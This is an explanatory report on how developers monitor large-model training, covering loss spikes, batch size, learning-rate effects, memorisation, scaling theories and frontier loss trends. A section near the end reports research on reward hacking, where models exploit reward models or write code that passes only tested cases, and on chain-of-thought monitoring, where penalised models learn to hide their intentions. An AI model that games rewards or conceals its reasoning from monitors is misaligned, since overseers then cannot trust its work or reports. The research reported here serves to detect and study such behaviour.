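Training a large model can take months, and a fault that nobody notices early wastes much of the money spent. Developers therefore watch the model closely as it trains. The average loss follows such a regular curve that a small deviation can reveal a mistake in the settings. Individual skills and memorised passages are harder to predict because the average doesn't show them. In reinforcement learning, the score that developers watch can keep rising after the model has started to get worse.

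### What developers watch

The main signal is the loss. Biderman and colleagues report that companies compare it with the forecast from a scaling law and use any gap to flag problems early in a run. Poor data, a badly chosen learning rate and a software bug can all raise the loss, so developers can't identify the problem from the gap alone.

A second signal is the size of the gradient. At each step the training algorithm calculates how steeply the loss would change if it changed each parameter slightly. The gradient *g* is the list of these slopes, and its size is

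$$\lVert g\rVert = \sqrt{g_1^2+g_2^2+g_3^2+\dots}$$

A sudden increase in the gradient's size often accompanies instability, so developers usually limit that size. If the limit is 1 and the gradient has a size of 5, the algorithm divides every slope by 5. The update keeps its direction but can't move the parameters too far.

This limit does not prevent every loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss that may or may not fade by itself. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022), in *PaLM*, reported about 20 spikes while training Google's 540-billion-parameter model. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text, and the spike did not return. When the team fed the same batches to a different checkpoint, the loss did not spike, so the cause was the combination of that text with a particular state of the parameters, rather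 than bad text alone. The team never fully explained the spikes.

Developers also test checkpoints on downstream tasks to find out whether useful abilities improve as the loss falls. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied small models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that scores improved most after about 1,000 steps. Between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, scores fell for every size except the largest, and fell most for the smallest models. On the harder tests, every model stayed at chance throughout, so a developer could not have used those scores to detect problems.

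### The critical batch size

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training text. A larger batch gives a better estimate, so the run needs fewer steps. The run also finishes sooner, because many processors can work on the batch at the same time. But once the estimate is accurate, adding more tokens to the batch mostly wastes compute.

McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) described this trade-off with a simple model in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. To reach a given loss with batch size *B*, a run needs

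$$S = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right) \text{ steps} \qquad\text{and}\qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right) \text{ tokens}$$

*S*_min is the number of steps a training run would need with a very large batch, *E*_min is the number of tokens it would need with a very small one, and *B*_crit is the critical batch size. A run at the critical size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. With a batch a quarter of that size, it takes five times the minimum steps but only 1.25 times the minimum tokens. With a batch four times the critical size, it takes 1.25 times the minimum steps and five times the minimum tokens.

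The critical batch size is a compromise between training time and total computation. Simon and colleagues point out that someone who cared only about computation would use one example per batch, while someone who cared only about time would put the whole dataset in one batch.

The best batch size also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. It was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. By starting a new run with small batches and enlarging them during training, they matched the loss of an earlier 1-billion-parameter model with 43% fewer steps.

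A developer who changes the batch size must also adjust the learning rate. With the simplest training algorithm, doubling both and halving the number of steps leaves the course of training almost unchanged. Developers usually train language models with adaptive algorithms, which scale the update for each parameter separately. Simon and colleagues report that theory suggests scaling the learning rate for these algorithms with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large would need twice the learning rate.

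### What lowering the learning rate does

Because each gradient is a noisy estimate, the parameters jitter around the course they would follow without noise, and this jitter raises the loss. The size of the jitter depends on the learning rate. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, approximate the loss as

$$L(\tau) \approx F(\tau) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\eta(\tau)\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma(\tau)$$

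Here τ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, a measure of how far training has progressed. *F* is the loss that training without noise would have reached by that point, η is the current learning rate, and Tr Σ is the total amount of noise in the gradient. If noise adds 0.10 to the loss at the full learning rate, cutting the rate to a tenth would reduce that addition to about 0.01, provided Tr Σ stayed the same, so the loss would drop by about 0.09. Training would then progress more slowly, because τ would grow by only a tenth as much with each step.

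The formula comes from a much simpler system than a language model, so Qiu and colleagues tested it on real training runs. They used the loss curves of models trained at a constant learning rate to predict the curves under several other schedules. A single fitted constant was enough for every schedule, model size and length of run they tried on a set of artificial images. But the theory is incomplete. In a separate test on another kind of network, including a term the theory requires sometimes made the predictions worse, and the team could not explain why.

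A model checkpoint from halfway through training, when the learning rate is high, has a higher loss than it would after a short period at a low rate. Developers who compare it with a smaller model that has finished training will therefore underestimate the larger model unless they allow for this difference.

### The edge of stability

If the learning rate is too high, training can diverge. The limit depends on how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. Take a single parameter *w* whose loss is ½λ*w*², where λ is the curvature. The slope is λ*w*, so one step of gradient descent gives

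$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\lambda w = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w$$

The parameter approaches its best value, zero, only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be less than 2/η. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the curvature λ must be below 20. If the curvature is 15, each step multiplies *w* by −0.5, so *w* changes sign each time but shrinks toward zero. If the curvature is 25, each step multiplies *w* by −1.5, and the swings grow.

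A network's sharpness is the largest curvature of its loss in any direction. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness in networks that learned to classify images. It rose steadily to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then hovered at or just above that value. Training should have broken down there according to the calculation for a single parameter, but the loss kept falling over the longer run.

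Simon and colleagues describe later theorists' explanation. Once the sharpness passes the limit, the parameters swing back and forth in the sharpest direction. Because the loss of a real network is not a perfect parabola, the swings push the parameters towards a region of lower curvature. The swings then die down, the sharpness rises again, and the cycle repeats. A higher learning rate therefore keeps the model in flatter regions as well as moving it faster.

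The 2/η result holds for the simplest form of gradient descent, in which each step uses all the training data. Developers train language models on small batches with adaptive algorithms, and theorists have not yet extended the full theory to that case. Developers can rely on the general pattern that high learning rates and small batches favour flatter solutions, but they cannot use 2/η to calculate a safe learning rate for a large model.

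### How closely runs of one recipe agree

Loss curves of different models look different because larger models train for longer and reach lower losses. Qiu and colleagues found that much of this difference disappears after a simple rescaling. For a model with *p* parameters, they calculated

$$\ell(x,p) = \frac{L(x\,t^*,p)-L_0}{L(t^*,p)-L_0}$$

where *t*\* is the compute-optimal number of training tokens for that size, *x* is the fraction of training completed and *L*₀ is the estimated floor of the loss. The result is the model's remaining distance from the floor, as a multiple of its distance at the end. Every curve ends at 1 by construction. But the curves also agreed along the way, and fell almost on top of one another.

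The formula for the best use of compute suggests why. At the best split between parameters and data, the size penalty and the data penalty stay in a fixed ratio *r*. If the data penalty falls as a power μ of the number of tokens, then

$$\ell(x) = \frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1}$$

and the number of parameters has dropped out. If *r* is 1 and μ is 0.3, for example, every model in the series will be 50% further from the floor after a tenth of its training than at the end, and 12% further at the halfway point. This form applies to a constant learning rate. Other schedules change the shape of the curve, but they change it in nearly the same way for every model.

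When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of the run, the agreement became surprisingly close. For up to the last half of training, rescaled curves from models of different sizes differed by less than the original curves of a single model trained with different seeds. This is possible because rescaling divides each curve by its own final value. A run that is high by chance late in training usually also finishes high, so the division cancels most of the random variation.

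The rescaled curves stop matching when developers scale a setting badly. In one experiment, the team used the same learning rate for every model width instead of adjusting it. The smaller models' final losses hardly changed, but their rescaled curves visibly separated. In another, the team increased the training data too quickly with model size, which made the scaling law only slightly worse but clearly disrupted the match between curves. Developers can therefore use rescaled curves to find scaling mistakes they would miss if they checked only the final loss.

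Qiu and colleagues used transformers of 10 to 80 million parameters, trained on images and chess games rather than ordinary text. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same agreement in families of language models whose width, depth, batch size and other settings changed together. The agreement appeared when those settings suited the amount of training data, and departures from it gave early warning of faults. Both studies support using the method on a series of models that a developer has already tuned. The method needs a good estimate of *L*₀, because Qiu and colleagues found that a value far from the best fit ruins the match. The refits of the Hoffmann data showed that a good estimate is hard to get.

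Two runs can have matching loss curves and still behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues took five sizes of the public Pythia models and trained each with nine new seeds, which changed both the initial parameters and the order of the text. With the five original runs, this gave 50 runs with up to 154 checkpoints each. Average scores were mostly consistent across the seeds of each size. To compare individual answers, the team used Cohen's kappa:

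$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*_o is the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer and *p*_e is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If the answers are spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree on about 62% of questions. A developer can expect a second run to have a similar average score, but cannot assume that it will get the same questions right.

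Two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were among the ten with 410 million parameters, and their scores were unusual compared with other seeds of that size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes. The researchers identified them with a simple rule based on standard deviations because they had too few tests for a formal comparison, but other methods gave the same two. A spike is therefore a useful warning sign, though these results don't show how often spikes do lasting damage in models a thousand times larger.

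### Skills that appear suddenly behind a smooth curve

Some abilities develop at similar times in different runs. In the Pythia models, answers stopped being random after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, regardless of size or seed. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to match pronouns to the right gender, and at the same time they suddenly developed a strong preference for male words. Biderman and colleagues also cite evidence that models learn in a common order, with predictions following the frequency of single words first, then of pairs, then of longer sequences.

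The average loss shows few of these changes, because thousands of small skills improve at different times and the resulting sudden drops in loss add up to a smooth decline. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), by Kangaslahti and colleagues, separates these drops by splitting up the loss. Each training step moves the parameters in many directions. For a given token, one direction's contribution to the change in loss is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction multiplied by the distance moved. The researchers kept a running total of these contributions over training and grouped tokens whose totals followed similar curves.

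Many of the groups corresponded to points of grammar. One contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its loss along one direction dropped suddenly. Two other groups were noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "my neighbour, a retired pilot", and phrases that look similar but are items in a list. As the loss along one direction fell for one of these two groups, it rose for the other, usually by less. The ordinary loss curves of these tokens were smooth, and grouping tokens by those curves revealed sudden changes only very early in training.

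These breakthroughs are changes in one component of the loss, and other components can offset them, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that nothing abrupt is happening. Nor does a sudden drop in one component prove that the model's behaviour changed suddenly. The method uses the model's parameters and gradients, so its evidence is not purely behavioural, but it does not reveal how the model carries out a skill.

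### Forecasting what a model will memorise

Memorisation is also hard to detect in an average, and it matters when training text includes private or copyrighted passages. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which passages the largest Pythia model would memorise, using either smaller, fully trained models or early checkpoints of the large model itself. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

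The early checkpoints gave better forecasts. When a checkpoint had memorised a passage, the finished model usually had too. But the finished model had also memorised many passages that the forecasts missed, and these misses matter most to a developer who wants to protect private data. The researchers concluded that their method was not good enough. Biderman and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2026.

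Later work helps explain why memorisation is difficult to forecast. The Pythia researchers had predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text they saw late in training. Their first experiments found no such effect, but later studies with better methods confirmed it. Models also forget early passages unless they see them again. One study found that models absorb passages most readily when they are 10 to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. Models also sometimes appear to have memorised text when they are only reconstructing a template or a common pattern. A forecast based on how often a passage appears would not account for any of these effects.

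### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Training a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal keeps lowering its loss, but it may also make the model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

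They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. In smaller, controlled experiments, they added random noise to the parameters of models at different stages of pretraining, and the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it can destroy more of what a model has learned when that model has trained for longer. Biderman and colleagues mention an earlier result that fits this account, in which early checkpoints of the model RoBERTa were the best starting point for training a hate speech detector.

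The amount of text may not be the only cause. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, studied a different small disturbance, storing the parameters with less precision. This did more damage after the learning rate fell near the end of pretraining, largely regardless of how much text the model had seen. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the learning rate schedule on models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Models trained at a constant learning rate scored worse as base models but better after fine-tuning, and they ended in flatter regions of the loss.

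This is consistent with the link between high learning rates and low sharpness. It also means choosing the base model with the lowest loss can produce a worse finished model. The drop in performance in the OLMo result was small, and the token count at which it appears probably depends on the recipe, so the result doesn't justify stopping every run early. A developer can check for the effect by fine-tuning several checkpoints and comparing the results.

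### When a rising reward no longer means a better model

In reinforcement learning, developers often score answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained to score highly on it will eventually exploit its mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. Then they optimised a language model against an imitation and tracked both scores. The imitation's score kept rising, while the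 true score rose and then fell.

They measured the strength of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The gain in the true score followed

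$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where α describes the initial benefit and β how quickly the reward model's errors take over. The constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-*n*, the true score peaks at *d* = α/2β. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the peak is a gain of 0.8 at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 answers gives *d* = 3 and a gain of only 0.6. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

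Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the true score fell, and the constants changed smoothly with reward model size. A developer could in principle use this to forecast when to stop, but the true score is difficult to measure. In this experiment, it came from another neural network rather than from people.

The rise and fall has held up better than any particular set of constants. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that this pattern is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that choose among generated answers, including best-of-*n*. For maths and code, developers now often replace the reward model with a program that checks answers. The program misjudges fewer answers, but a model can still pass a software test by writing code that handles only the tested cases. Nobody has established an equivalent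 of the Gao formula for this kind of training. The curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning describes the measured pass rate, so developers cannot use it to tell when that rate stops reflecting real ability.

Developers therefore look directly for shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacks. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that these thoughts often include a plan to get around the task. During one training run of a leading model, the researchers used GPT-4o to check the written reasoning for reward hacking in programming tasks. GPT-4o caught much more of it than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

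The OpenAI researchers found that a model penalised enough for such thoughts learns to hide its intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train only on the result and never on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, separate from any product, in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts also affect the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

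In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the evidence is one small run and one comparison.

Newer models may be less inclined to cheat. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A fall in detected cheating shows that models are cheating less only if the detector would still catch a model that had stopped mentioning it. Google could distinguish less cheating from unmentioned cheating in its own run because it had examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.

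## Theories of why the regularities hold

Developers used scaling laws for years before anyone could derive one from something simpler. Researchers now have several partial theories of why loss falls as it does. One, from 2026, uses two statistics of the text to correctly predict how quickly small models improve with more data. Other theories explain the curves differently, and they make conflicting predictions about what a change of data would do. None yet predicts the abilities and behaviours that developers most want to know about in advance.

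### What a theory adds to a fitted curve

In 1662 Robert Boyle reported that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. His measurements did not show where this rule would stop working. Later physicists explained the rule by treating a gas as many tiny particles that move freely and hit the walls of the container. The explanation assumes that the particles take up almost no space and hardly attract one another, so it also shows that the rule should fail in a strongly compressed gas, which it does.

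A developer should be able to learn from a theory of scaling laws what conditions the curve depends on, and so when to stop trusting it. Theories of training describe totals and averages, such as the loss over a whole body of text. They don't have to identify the computations a model uses to add two numbers, so they can't replace mechanistic understanding.

### Deriving an exponent from the statistics of language

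*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the scaling exponent for data from two properties of the text, instead of fitting it to training runs. It considers models with enough parameters and training time that only the amount of text limits their performance.

One property is how much earlier text helps with predicting the next token. Suppose a perfect predictor sees only the previous *n* tokens. Its loss is the conditional entropy *H*ₙ, which falls as *n* grows. The team assumed that it falls as a power law towards *H*_∞, the loss with unlimited context:

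$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

The other property is how strongly tokens *n* places apart are related. For every pair of tokens μ and ν, the team compared how often ν appears *n* places after μ with how often it would appear there by chance:

$$C_{\mu\nu}(n) = P(\mu,\ \text{then } \nu \text{ after } n \text{ places}) - P(\mu)\,P(\nu)$$

These differences form a large table. The strength of the relation is given by the table's largest singular value, a standard measure of its strongest pattern. This strength falls roughly as *n*^(−β).

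The exponent follows in four steps:

1. A model sees only a finite sample of text, and chance variation hides weak relations. In a sample of *P* tokens, this noise has a size of about 1/√*P*.
2. A relation at distance *n* stands out from the noise once *n*^(−β) exceeds 1/√*P*, apart from a constant. This requires *P* to be larger than about *n*^(2β).
3. The model can therefore make use of context up to a horizon *n*\*, which grows as *P*^(1/(2β)).
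4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, its loss will be close to that of a perfect predictor with *n*\* tokens of context:

$$L - H_\infty \;\propto\; (n^*)^{-\gamma} \;\propto\; P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}$$

The last step gives conditions for the result to hold, which a fitted curve does not. A model that learned slowly within its horizon would have a smaller exponent, and the team expects this of shallow networks and of programs that only count word sequences. The horizon must also stay well below the longest context the model can read, because more text can no longer extend the horizon once it gets close to that limit.

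### How well the prediction matches

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They found β by counting pairs of tokens. They could not find γ by counting, because their vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 550 billion contexts of three tokens. Instead, they trained models and recorded the loss at each context length. This loss can never be lower than *H*ₙ. As they added training text, the losses for short contexts converged to a curve that was nearly the same for models of different designs.

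| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent fitted to the first five points of the loss curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Exponent fitted to the first eight points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

With the TinyStories values, ten times as much text extends the horizon by a factor of 3.7 and reduces the gap between the loss and its floor by about 35%. The match gets worse as the fit includes more text. With twelve points, the TinyStories exponent falls to between 0.149 and 0.175, possibly because the horizon is nearing the models' context limit.

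The team also plotted a separate loss curve for each context length. If the theory is right, multiplying each loss by *n*^γ and dividing the amount of text by *n*^(2β) should make all the curves coincide, and they nearly did. The exception was a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with a β of about 0.65. The team did not explain this. To test the assumption of fast learning, they examined the losses for context lengths of up to 12 tokens after the horizon had passed those lengths. These losses approached their limits faster than the overall loss was falling, as the theory requires.

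Neither γ nor β was fitted to the overall loss curve. But γ came from models trained on the same text, so a developer could not have calculated the exponent before training any models. The formula also leaves out the floor, the effect of model size and the constant that multiplies the power law, all of which a developer needs to forecast an actual loss.

The horizons in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens. Leading developers train on trillions of tokens, and their models can read contexts of more than 100,000. In WikiText, the relation between tokens weakens at a different rate beyond a distance of about 32 tokens. If the theory still applies there, the exponent should change once the horizon passes that distance. A curve fitted to the earlier results would not predict this change.

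### Rival explanations

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose the *k*th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(1+*a*)). A model that has learned the first *K* skills still loses accuracy on all the rest, and their combined frequency is

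$$\sum_{k>K} k^{-(1+a)} \;\propto\; K^{-a}$$

The loss therefore falls as a smooth power law even if the model acquires each skill suddenly. Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly matched the observed exponent. The sorting is the weak point because there is no obvious way to decide where one skill ends and another begins.

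Word frequencies may also help explain the effect of model size. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derived how loss falls as width increases in a toy model that predicts each word from the one before it. Their curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text.

These theories all trace the exponent to the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the data exponent is about one third for almost any text. They attribute it to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. To become nearly certain of one option, a network must make its scores very large. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, show that the remaining loss shrinks as 1/*s*, where *s* is the typical size of the scores. The slope that drives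 further learning then shrinks as 1/*s*², which gives

$$\frac{ds}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{s^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \propto \tau^{1/3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L - L_\infty \propto \tau^{-1/3}$$

Here τ is again the sum of the learning rates so far, which grows roughly in step with the amount of text. In the public Pythia and OLMo models, the losses fell at about this rate. The scores that kept growing were in attention, the part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to use. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.28 to the Chinchilla data, and Besiroglu and colleagues fitted 0.37, so the two estimates lie on either side of one third.

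Liu and colleagues also object that Cagnetta and colleagues ignored the floor in their analysis. If the floor is half of the loss, fitting a power law to the total gives an exponent of 0.17 when the true one is 0.33. Ignoring the floor would lower the measured γ by a similar proportion, so the prediction could still match the fitted exponent even though both were too low.

Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts may be right, with the data setting the exponent early in training and softmax setting it later. Better text could increase the benefit of every further tenfold increase in scale if the data sets the exponent, but can only lower the constant in front if the exponent is fixed. Researchers could test whether the data sets the exponent by training models on collections with very different values of γ/(2β), for long enough to estimate the floor.

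Simon and colleagues call predicting scaling exponents a decisive test for any theory of scaling, and say that no theory yet passes it across realistic settings. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that even the power-law form may be an artifact of fits that allow too few alternatives.

### Laws before explanations

Simon and colleagues think this uncertainty is normal for a young science. Kepler, Boyle and Ohm found laws that others explained later, and engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, to develop in the same way.

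Theories of why the regularities hold draw on several lines of research. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and other networks become simpler when treated as infinitely wide. Real networks also follow some simple laws, such as scaling laws and the edge of stability, and networks with different designs often learn similar internal representations. The work on very wide networks has already produced a useful method for carrying a learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one, but the theory does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths developers use.

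One weakness of the comparison with physics is that the famous laws are the ones that survived. The Titius–Bode law, a simple eighteenth-century formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, gave nearly the right distance for Uranus, discovered in 1781, but was badly wrong for Neptune, discovered in 1846. Its success with Uranus had made the formula look like a law, but astronomers had no theory they could use to judge whether it would hold for planets farther out.

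### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues argue that even a curve fit that predicts well is not understanding. They want theories that explain why training produces a behaviour, and they propose three abilities as signs of progress: predicting a model's properties before training ends, intervening when a run is going wrong, and eventually designing training that reliably gives the desired properties. These abilities do not prove understanding, since someone could find a good recipe by trying enough combinations.

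Developers can predict a model's loss, but they are much further from being able to design its behaviour. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each occupation as often as they appear in US employment statistics. Matching the share of women in the training images to those statistics does not achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does. When OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before.

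Some engineers say they don't need a theory as long as experiments keep producing better systems. Biderman and colleagues accept that this approach has worked, but say that it gives little warning of failures and that success at one scale is a limited guide to the next. Their criticism is too pessimistic about loss, since forecasts across a factor of several hundred in compute have been accurate. It is fairer for individual abilities, and fairer still for side effects such as emergent misalignment, for which nobody had a trend to extrapolate.

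### Flight before aerodynamics and medicine before germ theory

Biderman and colleagues compare current AI research with early aviation and with medicine before germ theory. People in both fields knew some things reliably without a theory to explain them, and we can learn as much from their mistakes as from their successes.

In 1901 the Wright brothers measured the lift and drag of small model wings in a wind tunnel. Their tables helped them build an aeroplane that flew in 1903, long before a full theory of flight existed. But early wind tunnels misleadingly made thin wings look best, and most designers used them until tests in a larger German tunnel in 1917 showed the advantages of thick ones. Air flows differently around a small, slow wing than around a large, fast one. Engineers now allow for this with the Reynolds number, which combines size and speed with the density and viscosity of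 the fluid. Similarly, details that matter mainly in small language models distorted the advice Kaplan and colleagues gave about large ones. Language model developers have no equally general way to tell which small-scale results will hold for large models.

Doctors also learned a good deal from careful comparison. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, who did not know about germs, made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Bloodletting, by contrast, remained common for centuries, although even without germ theory doctors could have discovered that it rarely helped by counting how many patients recovered with and without it.

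Other mistakes were harder to avoid without knowing the cause. James Lind showed in 1747 that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, and the British navy began issuing lemon juice widely in 1795. In the 1860s, not knowing which ingredient mattered, the navy switched to West Indian limes, which seemed equivalent but contain much less vitamin C. Scurvy then broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875. A developer who replaces one collection of training text with another that gives the same loss takes a similar risk, because the new model may have different abilities.

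*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that aircraft engineers test whether a machine behaves as a well-understood theory predicts, while AI developers often use tests in place of a theory. Medicine also relies heavily on trials of treatments that doctors only partly understand, but human bodies hardly change from one decade to the next, so an old trial can remain a good guide. AI companies, by contrast, replace their models within months, often after changing the data and training method.

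## Trends across successive frontier models

AI companies release new models every few months, and researchers plot each model's results against its release date. Different measures can show different trends. In early 2026, the loss of OpenAI's base models began to fall much faster, but two broad measures of ability showed no change of pace. Outsiders don't know for certain what caused the acceleration, so they can't predict how long it will last.

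### How a trend differs from a scaling study

In a scaling experiment, researchers control the variable on the horizontal axis, but a trend across successive models is plotted against time. A company usually changes many things between releases, and it does not train the extra models needed to isolate the effect of each change.

The sample is also selective, because companies mostly release the models that turned out well and choose release dates partly for commercial reasons. Successive models often share data, code or even a base model, so a dozen points on a chart provide less information than a dozen independent experiments.

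### OpenAI's record of base-model loss

OpenAI measured 13 losses on its own code, for models ranging from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to those of late 2026. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values. The last two columns of the table convert these values into perplexity and the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the right token.

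| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major new mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

Loss fell very unevenly across successive models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, which GPT-5.5 later roughly matched. Most of the remaining improvement came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

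Cotra and Denain of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, got their two rates of decline (0.022 a year, then 0.156) by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, with the best fit at February 2026. They excluded an unreleased OpenAI model. With so few models, the ratio between the two slopes depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR puts it between four and ten.

### Why the decline might have sped up

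Part of the acceleration could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. If it needs 5% fewer tokens for a piece of code, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91/0.95, or about 0.96. An uncorrected error of that size would hide real progress between 2023 and 2025 and make the later decline look more sudden. But it would not explain why the loss fell during 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

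The test set raises other doubts. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Newer models also train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov found that open models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture were strongly correlated. The choice of code therefore probably matters little, although OpenAI's models could be different.

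The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once it had fixed its pretraining problems, the company could apply this backlog of research and train with much more computing power than before.

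This account explains both the flat years and the jump, and it fits the dates. It also makes the long-run average a better guide than either the slow or the fast rate. Loss for OpenAI's models fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 by November 2026, an average decline of roughly 0.04 a year. That is about twice the slow rate and a quarter of the fast one.

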